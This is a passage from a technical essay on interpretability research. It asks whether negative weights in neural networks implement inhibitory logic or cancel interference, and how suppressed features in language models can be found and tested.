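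Positive interference is worse than negative interference because it can switch on a feature that should be off. This network cannot avoid it entirely, because it has 100 features in 20 dimensions, where at most 40 directions can have pairwise overlaps that are all zero or negative.

Olah and colleagues consider two ways to define an interference weight. Under the first, interference is the difference between a weight's actual value and its ideal value, the value it would have if the features did not have to share dimensions. Under the second, a weight is real if removing it noticeably raises the network's loss, and interference if the loss stays the same or falls.

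These definitions can give different answers for a negative weight that cancels noise. Suppose A and B usually occur together, and A has an accidental weight of 0.3 to an unrelated feature C. A weight of −0.3 from B to C would cancel the error. The ideal weight from B to C is 0, so the negative weight is interference by the comparison with ideal weights. But removing it would raise the loss, so it is real by the loss test. So even if removing a negative weight raises the loss, the weight may not implement logic.

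A large weight can also be interference. In a second toy model, Olah and colleagues put 128 features into 16 dimensions and had the model learn a sparse set of random connections. Real and interference weights overlapped strongly in size, so a cut-off based on size would have discarded weak real weights or kept strong interference weights. In a one-layer language model, they saw a similar overlap for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing data as text.

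Some of the largest negative weights appeared between features that never occur together. The experiment used two sets of 100 features, and every example activated two features from a single set. Weights between the sets varied more than weights within a set. Large negative weights between the sets do almost no harm because ReLU outputs 0 for any negative input. If A is on only when B should be off, A can push B's input far below zero without changing B's output. On a list of weights, the connection looks like the rule "B and not A", but in the data nothing excites B when A is on, so B would be off even without the connection. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" circuit, by contrast, inhibition turns off features that are on by default.

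Researchers can tell more about a weight from whether it reappears when they train the network again than from its size. Olah and colleagues trained the first toy model twice from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one model did not predict those in the other. This test can fail too, because some toy models arrive at the same arrangement of features every time, so their interference weights also match.

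These models show that negative weights can be accidental, but they cannot show how often this happens in a language model. In the two main models, every ideal weight is zero or positive, so the task has no inhibitory logic to learn, and any negative weight between different features counts as interference by the first definition. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments presented at a lab meeting.

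### Matched excitation and inhibition

Examining individual inputs still leaves it unclear whether negative weights compute or cancel noise. The maximally tense images of Hamblin and colleagues strongly excite and inhibit a feature at the same time, which suggests that keeping the feature off serves a purpose. But their toy models show that unrelated features can produce the same pattern.

Hamblin and colleagues trained one set of networks to compute the absolute values of six independent numbers. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), 12 hidden neurons can do this exactly, and in networks of that size each input excited only its own output. They then trained networks with 10, 8 and 6 hidden neurons on data in which most inputs were 0. In these smaller networks, each input also sent strong excitation to unrelated outputs, along with enough inhibition to keep them off.

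Two neurons are enough to illustrate this. Let feature A activate both neurons, and let feature B activate only the first. The network can read B as

neuron 1 − neuron 2

When only A is on, B's readout receives excitation of 1 and inhibition of 1, which cancel to 0. When only B is on, the readout is 1. The negative weight removes what A adds to B's readout through the shared neuron, and A has no logical connection to B.

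Hamblin and colleagues trained other networks to compute the XOR of six pairs of inputs. With enough hidden neurons, switching on both inputs of a pair produced excitation from an OR feature and inhibition from an AND feature. XOR requires this inhibition. With fewer neurons, the networks again showed strong excitation and inhibition between unrelated pairs. Researchers can't tell the logical cases from the accidental ones unless they already know which inputs belong together.

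This is a problem for explanations that include only excitation. If A excites and inhibits an unrelated feature B equally, an explanation can safely leave out both effects, but if it leaves out only the inhibition, A appears to cause B. An explanation can therefore safely ignore negative weights that merely cancel noise only if it also ignores that noise.

Hamblin and colleagues looked for signs of interference in InceptionV1. They took 20 random units per layer, found the images with the most excitation and inhibition for each unit, and calculated the share of distinct images among them. In deeper layers, different units increasingly shared these images, although the images that activated the units most were nearly all different in every layer. This points to interference, because inhibition that served each unit's own logic should usually involve different images for different units. But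 an image that strongly activates most of the previous layer would also produce high excitation and inhibition in many units, and the measure does not show what share of the inhibition is noise.

### Negative values in language models

In most current language models, the sign of a weight is an even weaker guide to its role, because the neurons do not use ReLU. The common alternatives, GELU and SiLU, can output negative values. SiLU turns an input of −5 into about −0.03 and an input of −1 into about −0.27, so raising the input from −5 to −1 lowers the output. The theorem about monotone networks requires activations that never decrease as their input increases, so it does not apply directly to these neurons.

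Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested whether models use this negative range. A pre-activation is the weighted sum that a neuron passes to its activation function. In each layer, they selected the 1% of neurons whose pre-activations were distributed least like a bell curve. They set these neurons' negative pre-activations to 0 and changed nothing else.

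This small change made Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B much worse at preferring a grammatical sentence to an almost identical ungrammatical one. It also raised their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Extending the change to 2% of neurons doubled the perplexity of Llama and Mistral.

For comparison, Kong and colleagues applied the same change to the neurons whose distributions were closest to a bell curve, until perplexity had risen by the same amount. They had to change between 20% and 50% of the neurons, depending on the model, and grammar stayed mostly intact. But this did more harm than changing the 1% on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning. Llama's error rate rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 when they changed the 1%. So changing the 1% didn't damage grammar just by making the model worse in general.

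One neuron in Pythia 1.4B suggests how this works. Kong and colleagues looked for pairs of words, such as "for" and "the", that give the neuron similar inputs but produce very different responses. In eight of the ten most separated pairs, both pre-activations were negative, but one was much lower than the other. Setting both to 0 removes the distinction.

This is good evidence that negative values carry information, but not direct evidence about negative weights. A pre-activation can be negative because a negative weight multiplies a positive input or because a positive weight multiplies a negative one, and the experiment does not distinguish these cases.

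The three models that Kong and colleagues tested for grammar also have gated neurons, which multiply two sums:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. When the gate is open, meaning clearly positive, the activation has the same sign as the second sum, so the neuron adds some amount of w if that sum is positive and subtracts some if it is negative.

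A neuron can promote a word with a negative activation, which reverses the neuron's output vector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" this way, both in text about the password cracker John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who read only the output vector would conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

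Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign. The two features add opposite vectors, but at high activations they respond to nearly unrelated directions in the input. Transcoder features often divide neurons the same way. In the later layers of the models they studied, about half or more of transcoder activity came from features that closely match one sign of a single neuron. A transcoder feature's activation is never negative, so a transcoder can represent a neuron's negative side as a positive feature with a reversed output vector. The number of negative weights a model appears to have therefore depends on the units researchers use to describe it.

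### Is there less interference than researchers thought?

Recent work on neurons also questions how much noise there is to cancel. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, which said that InceptionV1 stores its car feature in neurons that mainly detect dogs. Cammarata now says this was a mistake, because no later neuron reads the car feature back out of that combination of neurons.

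In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. Roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Shone and Dunlap, in Anthropic's fellows programme, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If neurons rarely mix unrelated concepts, there should be less interference for negative weights to cancel, and more of these weights may compute logic.

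These figures mostly describe strong activations, while interference may consist of many weak ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but clearly harder to interpret over their full range of activations. Cammarata notes that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

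Weak activations may not matter much. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in which neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This result fits a model with little interference, but it also fits one with a lot of interference that mostly cancels out, because removing the weak activations removes both the noise and whatever cancels it.

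The result also comes from a single model, which splits its neurons into groups and uses only some of the groups for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. To stay within that limit, the largest Gemma 3 model, which uses all its neurons on every token, had to keep 21.5% of them, compared with 37.9% for the smallest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token.

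### An experiment that could separate logic from noise

Some negative weights compute and others cancel noise. Small networks use inhibition to compute negated inputs and to correct for shared neurons, sometimes within the same neuron. In language models, inhibition in the "can't answer" circuit determines the answer, but none of these studies measures what share of a model's negative weights does anything similar.

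A first step would be to retrain the Boolean networks of Adler and colleagues without allowing negative weights, using different numbers of hidden neurons. For an OR of ANDs, one neuron per AND is enough in principle. If training reached a low error with somewhat more neurons than that, the negative witnesses would be a way of coping with shared neurons. If it did not, they would also help training find a solution, even though the formula does not require them.

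Researchers could train two copies of a language model from different random starting points, match their features, and look for the connections that appear in both. They would then remove the connections that appear in only one copy, both positive and negative. Removing only the negative ones would leave the noise they had been canceling, and the resulting errors would look like the loss of a computation. If the model still worked, researchers would then remove the remaining negative connections and see which answers change.

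The result would be most informative on prompts where related features both excite and inhibit the same target, because inhibition can then decide whether the target is active. The main difficulty would be matching features between copies. If two copies split the same concept into different features, a real inhibitory connection could appear in only one of them, and the experiment would wrongly discard it as noise.

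## Do the lower bounds reach the features of a language model?

The exponential lower bounds apply to networks whose inputs mark only what is present. Whether such bounds limit explanations built from positive features depends on whether the explanation starts from the text the model reads or from features that a dictionary has learned.

### Starting from the tokens

Each position in a text holds exactly one token, so if each possible token has its own bit, "not this token" is the sum of the other bits at that position, all with positive weights. The implications for network size are derived from the definitions, not taken from a published finding.

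Take a threshold gate that responds to "bank" in the second position unless the first word is "river":

bank₂ − river₁ ≥ 1

Now add 1 to the weight of every possible token in the first position. Exactly one of those tokens is there, so the sum rises by 1 on every text, and raising the threshold by 1 leaves the gate's output unchanged. If the vocabulary were only "the", "savings", "river" and "bank", the new condition would be

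bank₂ + the₁ + savings₁ + bank₁ ≥ 2

The weight on "river" is now 0, and no weight is negative. The same shift works for every gate that takes tokens as input. Where a gate takes the outputs of other gates as input, complements can replace the negative weights, as in any threshold circuit. So a threshold network that has S gates and takes tokens as input has an equivalent with positive weights and at most 2S gates.

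This rules out an exponential gap for such networks. A text can state the matching problem by listing every worker-job pair, with "yes" or "no" after each. The lower bound for matching does not apply to a network that reads this text, because each "no" is the complement of a "yes".

The number of connections can grow much faster than the number of gates. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, replacing one negative weight in the gate for "bank" takes 99,999 positive ones.

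For ReLU neurons, the shift works in the first layer because it leaves the sum inside the ReLU unchanged. It fails in the next layer. Suppose a neuron there has a negative weight on h = ReLU(z), and h never exceeds 5. The shift would replace h with 5 − h, which levels off as −z rises, and ReLU neurons with non-negative weights cannot compute a function that levels off.

We can get around this by giving up features as the units of the circuit. A computer stores each activation in a fixed number of bits and does its arithmetic with logic gates, so a language model running on a computer is a large Boolean circuit that takes tokens as input. Carrying every signal together with its complement removes the NOT gates and roughly doubles the size of the circuit, apart from some extra gates for the complements of the tokens. A purely positive equivalent of moderate size therefore always exists, but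 its units are the binary digits of activations, and nobody could read an explanation written in them.

### Why dictionaries leave complements out

Interpretability researchers usually start from learned features, and a sparse dictionary has little room for complements. A feature that is active on 0.1% of tokens has a complement that is active on 99.9%. Let f be 1 when the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and let d be its direction. The dictionary can add f·d to its reconstruction, or it can add d every time through its bias and let the complement take it away again:

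f·d = d − (1 − f)·d

The reconstruction is the same whether the dictionary contains the feature or its complement. Over 1,000 tokens, though, the feature is active once and the complement 999 times, so if each activation is penalized equally, the complement's total penalty is 999 times as large. Training should therefore remove the complement from the dictionary. Like the argument about tokens, this follows from the definitions and is not an experimental result.

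A researcher could add the complements afterwards, but the active features would no longer be sparse. In the dictionary of 10 million features that Ameisen and colleagues trained, 88 features are active on each token on average. With the complements added, almost 10 million more would be active on every token.

The overhead is large even for a single target. Suppose feature A excites a target with strength 8, and the target's threshold is 5. Each of another 50 features is active on 0.1% of tokens and can inhibit the target with strength 2. The table compares the two ways of writing this down.

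| | Inhibitory weights | Positive weights on complements |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of active edges from the 50 features or their complements | 0.05 | 49.95 |
| Threshold of the target | 5 | 105 |
| A's share of the input when none of the 50 features is active | 100% | 7% |

Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs by each node's share of the input, so the one feature that matters would look minor. If one of the 50 features becomes active, the graph with inhibitory weights gains an edge of −2. The positive graph loses one of its 50 edges, and nothing in the graph shows that it is missing.

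A feature for the opposite can sometimes replace a negation and use fewer resources. In a text that describes a person as either male or female, a feature for "male" can stand in for "not female". The "male" and "female" features are both inactive on most tokens, so neither uses many resources. The substitution fails wherever both are inactive.

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, object to splitting a two-sided concept into two features. Their dictionary allows negative activations, and one of its features is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". This feature can excite a target in one case and inhibit it in the other through a single fixed weight. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises the same objection, because splitting doubles the number of dictionary entries each such concept takes up.

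It isn't clear that signed features describe models better. Zhu and colleagues report more accurate reconstructions with signed features in four language models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the opposite on Pythia-160M, possibly because of differences in training.

### Dictionaries with a fixed number of active features

Some dictionaries use a rule called TopK, which keeps only the k largest activations. Every token then has exactly k active features, so the patterns of which features are on lie on a slice. The theorem about slices applies, and the shift used for tokens gives an even simpler construction. We derive this too from the definitions.

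With k = 3, take a gate that tests

2f₁ + f₂ − 4f₃ ≥ 1

Adding 4 to the weight of every feature in the dictionary raises the sum by 12 on every token, so the threshold becomes 13. The new weights are 6 on f₁, 5 on f₂, 0 on f₃ and 4 on every other feature. If f₁, f₂ and some unrelated feature are on, the sum is 15 and the gate responds. If f₃ replaces f₂, the sum is 10 and the gate does not respond. The gate needs no helpers, but in a dictionary of 16,000 features it now has 15,999 positive weights instead of two positive weights and one negative.

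This construction can fail when activation strengths vary. Suppose f₁ and f₃ have a strength of 1 and an unrelated feature has a strength of 5. The original sum is −2, so the gate should stay off. The shifted sum is 6 + 0 + 20 = 26, which switches it on. A similar failure occurs when the number of active features varies, as it does from token to token in dictionaries that use ReLU or JumpReLU.

One extra unit can repair both problems. Let N be a number that the total activation never exceeds, and let the unit compute

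s = N − (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The features and s now always add up to N. So if we add 4 to every feature's weight, give s a weight of 4 and raise the threshold by 4N, the result stays the same for any strengths and any number of active features. In the example, with N = 20, s is 13 and the sum is 6 + 0 + 20 + 52 = 78, which is below the new threshold of 81, so the gate stays off. The same unit can serve every target in the next layer, and ReLU targets also receive the same input as before. A deeper network needs one such unit for each layer, because each layer has its own total.

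All the inhibition in a network of non-negative features can therefore pass through one extra unit per layer. This adds very few units, but the resulting network is very hard to interpret. Whenever f₃ becomes active, s falls, and every target loses some of its input. To make up for that loss, f₃ needs a positive weight to each target it should leave unchanged, so a feature that inhibited one target now appears to excite all the others.

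The TopK rule is also a form of inhibition. With k = 2 and inputs of 5, 4 and 3, the first two features are active. If the third input rises to 4.5, the second feature switches off, although its input has not changed. A network of TopK features can therefore violate monotonicity even if all its weights are positive. This competition also keeps the number of active features fixed, which makes complements easy to compute.

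### Exclusions hidden inside features

A sparsity penalty works against "not B", but it can favour "A and not B", which is active less often than A alone. This explains absorption, as with the feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) reproduced absorption with artificial data in *A is for Absorption*. They generated inputs from four known features and trained a sparse autoencoder with four units to recover them. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four.

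They then changed the data so that feature 1 could be active only together with feature 0. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs and feature 1 on 5%. One unit now responded to feature 0 only when feature 1 was absent, and another unit represented both features together. This reduced the average number of active units for these two features from 0.30 to 0.25, and the reconstruction was just as good.

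The same thing happens in dictionaries for language models. One for Gemma 2 2B has a unit for words that start with S, but the unit stays off for "short". A unit specific to "short" supplies the first-letter information instead. Switching that unit off strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but it had no significant effect once Chanin and colleagues had removed the part of the unit's direction that stands for "starts with S". They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. *SAEBench* (2025) also describes partial absorption, in which the general unit stays weakly active.

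A dictionary of non-negative features can therefore hide inhibition inside a feature. To stay off for "short", the general unit must put a negative weight on some sign of that word. An explanation might then use only positive edges between features and still depend on an exclusion that no edge represents. But absorption is weak evidence about the model's own computation. In the artificial data, feature 1 never inhibited feature 0, so the exclusion came entirely from how the dictionary was trained.

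### What a readable XOR shows

Researchers can sometimes read the XOR of two unrelated properties from a language model's activations with a linear probe, a weighted sum trained to detect a property. XOR is not monotone, so computing it requires inhibition, but that inhibition may come from a negative weight in the probe rather than from the model. If A, B and A AND B are all readable from a layer, the probe can subtract twice the AND from A + B, as the small XOR network does.

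*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) shows how a layer can make XOR readable without being trained to do so. The networks, which typically had 1,000 neurons, were trained to make the AND of every pair of their 100 inputs readable, with three inputs on at a time. In a representative network, each neuron had a weight of about 0.1 on some inputs and about −0.25 on the rest, so every neuron contributed to every output rather than acting as a separate positive detector.

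For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to the signs of their weights on those two inputs. The table gives Newgas's approximate activity for each group, without the noise from other inputs.

| Inputs on | P: both weights positive | Q: only the first positive | R: only the second positive | T: both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
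| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The next layer can read AND as 4(P + T − Q − R). Newgas points out that other weights give any other truth table. For XOR, the table implies

(Q + R − 2T) / 0.15

This is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. Its largest weight is about 13, compared with 4 for AND, so it amplifies noise more. XOR is thus a by-product of a layer trained only on AND. The layer contains many inhibitory weights, but AND is monotone, so it does not need them.

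*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tested probes that could use only a model's scores for the basic properties. At all six layers tested in each of two Pythia models, these probes had to multiply scores to read the XOR of two properties, A and B. If a linear probe can read the XOR from the activations, it must therefore use something other than those scores, such as a direction for A AND B, so its success is better evidence for conjunctive features than for inhibition.

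### Features that respond to absence

Experiments that change a network's input give stronger evidence. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, looked in image classifiers for units that become more active when something is absent. For each unit in the last layer before the classification, they took the 100 images that activated it most. They then pasted a small patch into a random corner of each image, using either a random patch or one of those that activated the unit least. The table gives the average activation.

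| | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| With a random patch | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| With a least activating patch | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

In VGG19, the chosen patches reduced the activation by about two thirds, compared with a tenth for random patches. Since the patch covered only one corner of the original image, something in the patch must have inhibited the unit.

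Hesse and colleagues also tested an older method that labels units with logical formulas, including some with NOT. Patches showing the supposedly excluded concept had no more effect than random patches. The method checks where a unit and a concept do not overlap in a set of images, which can happen without any inhibition.

The units that Hesse and colleagues examined more closely often responded to parts of one animal together with the absence of parts of a similar one, such as a Border Collie without signs of a Leonberger. This is another case of "A and not B". A unit that responded only to the absence of Leonbergers would be active on almost every image.

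An explanation that covers only what is present can miss such a rule. In another experiment, Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch next to it. They applied a standard correction that discourages the classifier from treating the patch as evidence for "benign", then tested it on pictures with the patches next to the malignant lesions. It recognised only 17% of the malignant lesions, apparently because it still used the absence of a patch as evidence for "malignant". Correcting for that as well raised the figure to 43%.

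Hesse and colleagues leave language models to future work. Studies of negated questions suggest that language models sometimes replace an absence with positive alternatives. For example, *How Language Models Process Negation* notes that a model can represent "not gas" by promoting solids and liquids. In a category with few members, "not this one" means "one of the others", as it does for tokens. The paper reports signs of such representations in more than 80% of its examples.

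Language models often fail to replace their answer when a question is negated. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* tested eight models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" On questions they had answered correctly without the negation, the models changed their answer only 29% to 63% of the time on average. The new answer was usually of the right kind, and was often one the models tended to give, such as Paris. The models were more likely to repeat the original answer when it was one they tended to give. A model that represented "any city except Madrid" as a sum over the other cities should not answer "Madrid".

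### Typical inputs and approximate answers

If an explanation starts from features that only mark presence, with neither complements nor a fixed total, computing some functions without inhibition can still take an exponentially larger circuit. But the lower bounds are for functions such as perfect matching, and none of the studies above shows a language model computing anything similar from its features.

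The bounds also assume a standard of accuracy that language models don't have to meet, though how much this matters varies from theorem to theorem. Krishnan and Mossel give an extreme case, in which the inputs select some of the first n prime numbers and the output is the square root of their product. With the primes 2, 3 and 5, the eight possible outputs are 1, √2, √3, √5, √6, √10, √15 and √30. A ReLU network with d layers of w neurons can compute the output exactly only if wᵈ is at least proportional to 2ⁿ, even with negative weights. But a threshold circuit of constant depth and size polynomial in n and N can compute the first N binary digits, so the difficulty comes entirely from requiring infinitely many digits, which no language model represents.

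Rounding does not remove the gap that comes from inhibition, because Mikulincer and Reichman's bound holds for any error below ½. But it is a worst-case bound, and *A Negative Comment on Negations* notes that theoretically weak structures can perform well in machine learning when they don't have to be right in the worst case. Positive networks could therefore plausibly do well on ordinary text, though this does not prove it.

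Sparse features make it easier to fit a behaviour with a monotone function. Such a fit is impossible only if every feature active in some accepted example is also active in a rejected one, which will rarely happen when so few features are active. Almost any behaviour on a sample of text should therefore have some monotone description in terms of all the features, though it may be just a list of memorised cases. If the description can use only a small group of related features, this kind of overlap between examples is much more likely.

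No lower bound applies to an attribution graph for a single prompt, because the bounds concern networks that have to handle all inputs and such a graph only has to account for one. The bounds could matter for a single set of rules meant to hold across many prompts.

### A small positive rule can still be wrong

A model may use inhibition even when a small positive circuit would give the same answers, as the "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku illustrates. The model's answers about Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan both fit a positive rule, which is to decline when the "unfamiliar name" features are active. This rule is simpler than the circuit Anthropic's researchers described, which uses inhibition.

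But the rule conflicts with their experiments. It wrongly predicts that activating these features on the Jordan question makes the model decline, and it cannot explain the effect of inhibiting the "known answer" features. The circuit with inhibition explains only the second result.

The lower bounds therefore do not show that a positive explanation of a language model has to be enormous. The replacements for negation that add little to a network's size preserve its outputs but change the steps that lead to them, so they do not show that such an explanation is right. To find out which features inhibit which, researchers have to change the features and observe the model.

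## Can suppressed features be found at a workable cost?

Researchers have to pick out two features before an experiment can show that one inhibits the other. This is hard when the inhibited feature is off, because its activation is 0, like that of almost every other feature in the dictionary. Standard ways of ranking features by importance can also give a score of 0 to the features that suppress it.

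### How a ReLU hides its suppressors

Take one unit that a excites and b inhibits:

c = ReLU(a − 2b)

If a and b are both 1, the sum is −1 and c is 0. A common way to measure b's effect on c is to multiply b's activation by the gradient, the slope of c with respect to b. ReLU is flat below zero, so a small change in b leaves c at 0. The slope is therefore 0 and so is the product, even though removing b raises c from 0 to 1.

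Attribution graphs partly avoid this problem, because their edges describe the sum inside the activation function, not its output. If c had a node, the edge from b would be −2. But c has no node because it is inactive, so the researcher has to know in advance that c is worth adding.

Removing features one at a time would reveal b in this example, but not if there is a second suppressor, d:

c = ReLU(a − 2b − 2d)

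| Removed | Sum when a, b and d start at 1 | c |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3 | 0 |
| b | −1 | 0 |
| d | −1 | 0 |
| b and d | 1 | 1 |

Removing either suppressor alone changes nothing, so someone who tests features one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Testing pairs takes far more runs. Claude 3.5 Haiku has an average of 235 active features per token, so a 20-token prompt has about 4,700. Removing each feature once takes about 4,700 runs, while removing every pair takes about 11 million. If there are three suppressors, removing every set of three takes about 17 billion runs.

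### Searching among inactive features

Ameisen and colleagues can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect it matters. But tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, and few of them are relevant to the answer. Relying on suspicion also means that researchers can no longer explore the graph without a hypothesis.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found the "can't answer" features by comparing contrastive pairs of prompts, such as the questions about Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan, and considering only features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. This takes one extra run per pair and cuts the candidates from tens of millions to at most a few hundred per token.

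A contrastive pair can also reveal a feature that has several suppressors. If b and d both respond to a famous name, an unfamiliar name turns both off at once, as in the last row of the table. But the researcher has to guess what to change. A pair that differs only in the name will not reveal a feature that the wording of the question suppresses.

Ameisen and colleagues also suggest looking for inactive features that are only "one ablation away" from being active, which needs less guesswork. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 5 and a total input of 3, which includes an edge of −4 from an active feature. Without that edge the input would be 7, so the feature is a candidate. Because direct effects in the graph are linear, one calculation per active feature could give its edges to all the inactive ones. The 20-token prompt would need about 4,700 calculations, each covering millions of possible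 targets. This search would leave out indirect effects and changes in attention.

This search would still miss c when both b and d suppress it. It would also return features that are close to their thresholds but would not affect the answer if active, so researchers would need to rank the candidates by their likely effect on the output.

We can detect multiple suppressors by ignoring all the negative inputs at once and checking whether the positive ones, which Hamblin and colleagues call E+, exceed the threshold. In the example, E+ is 1, which is enough to activate c. But interference can also make E+ high, so this test would return some false candidates.

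### Why co-occurrence discards the strongest inhibition

Weights between features are the same on every prompt, so a list of them includes inactive features, but many of these weights are interference. Keeping only weights between features that are often active together could filter out interference, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it would also miss important inhibitory weights.

Suppose feature A is active on 100 tokens and has a weight of −4 to each of three targets.

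| Target | Tokens where its other inputs would activate it | Tokens where it is active together with A | Effect of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| B2 | 100 | 0 | Turns B2 off every time |
| B3 | 100 | 100 | Weakens B3 but never turns it off |

The filter keeps only the weight to B3. It drops the weight to B2, which has the largest effect, along with the accidental weight to B1. To tell those two apart, a filter would need the second column, which depends on the targets' inputs. Recording inputs for every inactive feature takes far more work than recording the few hundred active features.

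Averaging over a dataset can have the same effect. Ameisen and colleagues proposed target-weighted expected residual attribution, which averages one feature's effect on another, counting tokens more heavily when the target is more active. B2 is never active when A is, so A's average effect on it is 0. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Insights* that these averages often differ substantially from the raw weights and depend on the choice of dataset.

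WeightLens selects unusually large weights and uses them to list tokens that might activate a feature. It then runs those tokens through the model and keeps only the ones that activate the feature. This takes little compute because it needs neither a large dataset nor a second language model to write the descriptions. But the last step excludes tokens that inhibit the feature, so the final description covers only what excites it.

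### Finding several suppressors with two kinds of intervention

The example with two suppressors is a case of a general problem in circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a model that perform a task. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, study this problem with three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate adds their separate effects.

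Most methods use noising, which runs the model on a "clean" prompt and replaces one activation at a time with its value from a "corrupted" prompt that leads to a different answer. This finds the inputs of AND and ADDER gates but can miss those of OR gates, because the remaining input keeps the gate on. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores one clean activation at a time. It finds the inputs of OR and ADDER gates but can miss those of AND gates.

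We can apply both to c = ReLU(a − 2b − 2d), where a is 1 on both prompts, and b and d are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Intervention | c before | Change to b | c after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 |
| Denoising | 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 |

Denoising reveals b and d individually, so the researcher doesn't need to test pairs. Chen and colleagues classify an edge that only denoising finds as part of an OR gate, which fits here because either b or d is enough to keep c off. But if the researcher swaps the clean and corrupted prompts, only noising finds the two edges, and the same suppressors are classified as inputs of an AND gate. With a single suppressor, both interventions find the edge, so it is classified as an ADDER.

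The method finds suppressors but doesn't identify them as such, because none of its three labels indicates inhibition and the scheme has no NOT gate. To identify them, a researcher would also have to check whether c falls when b rises. The method needs a pair of prompts that switches the suppressors on and off.

Chen and colleagues tested the combined method on GPT-2 small, using three tasks that included the sentences about Mary and John. For a given number of edges, removing the circuits it found damaged the model's performance more than removing those found by noising alone, which suggests that the combined method had found more of the backup paths. Its results also depended less on chance. When they repeated one search method with 30 random seeds on the Mary and John task, circuits of 5,000 edges differed from one another by 127 fewer edges on average than with noising alone. The combined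 method needs roughly two interventions per edge instead of one. Its circuits reproduced the model's answers about as well as those found by noising alone, so a test that compares only answers would miss the improvement.

### Signed features

A dictionary with signed activations can make some suppression visible. In the first example, c would have an activation of −1 instead of 0 and could appear as a node. This works only if inhibition clearly outweighs excitation. If a is 2 and b is 1, the two cancel and c is 0 again. Signed dictionaries also discard small values to stay sparse. Zhu and colleagues keep only the activations with the largest absolute values, and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* sets everything between a negative and a positive threshold to 0.

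Even when a negative value survives, it is a poor guide to which concept the model has ruled out. A feature that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" is not suppressing "man" whenever the text mentions a woman. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, raising or lowering a single signed feature moved the model's behaviour in opposite directions, but adjusting pairs of supposedly opposite non-negative features did not. In a blinded audit, however, the two sides of a signed feature rarely had meanings that could be named as opposites.

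Signed dictionaries need no prior hypothesis, but they have to be trained. The experiments in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, including failed runs, took about 4,200 hours on cloud machines with GPUs, for two models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The trained dictionaries describe activations more compactly, but finding which feature inhibited which still takes a separate analysis.

### Tracing circuits through neurons

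In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the model's own neurons, which avoids training a dictionary. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on making verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference between verb forms almost perfectly. Their scoring method needs one backward pass through the model, compared with ten for the older method they tested.

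One version of the method uses pairs of prompts, such as "the parents" and "the parent". It scores each neuron as

(activation on the first prompt − activation on the second) × slope of the output with respect to the neuron

If c is 0 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, the difference is −1, so c can get a large score on the first prompt even though it is off there. The single-prompt version multiplies the slope by c's own activation, so c scores 0 on that prompt. Working with neurons still requires a contrast between prompts.

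Nor does finding c explain what turned it off. To score the edge from b to c, the method has to go back through c's activation function, which is where the gradient failed in the first example. Llama's neurons use SiLU, which is never completely flat over a whole range, and Arora and colleagues treat it as multiplying its input by a fixed factor. In a simplified neuron that computes SiLU(a − 2b), the consequences depend on how strong the suppression is:

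| a and b | Score for b | Actual change in c if b is removed |
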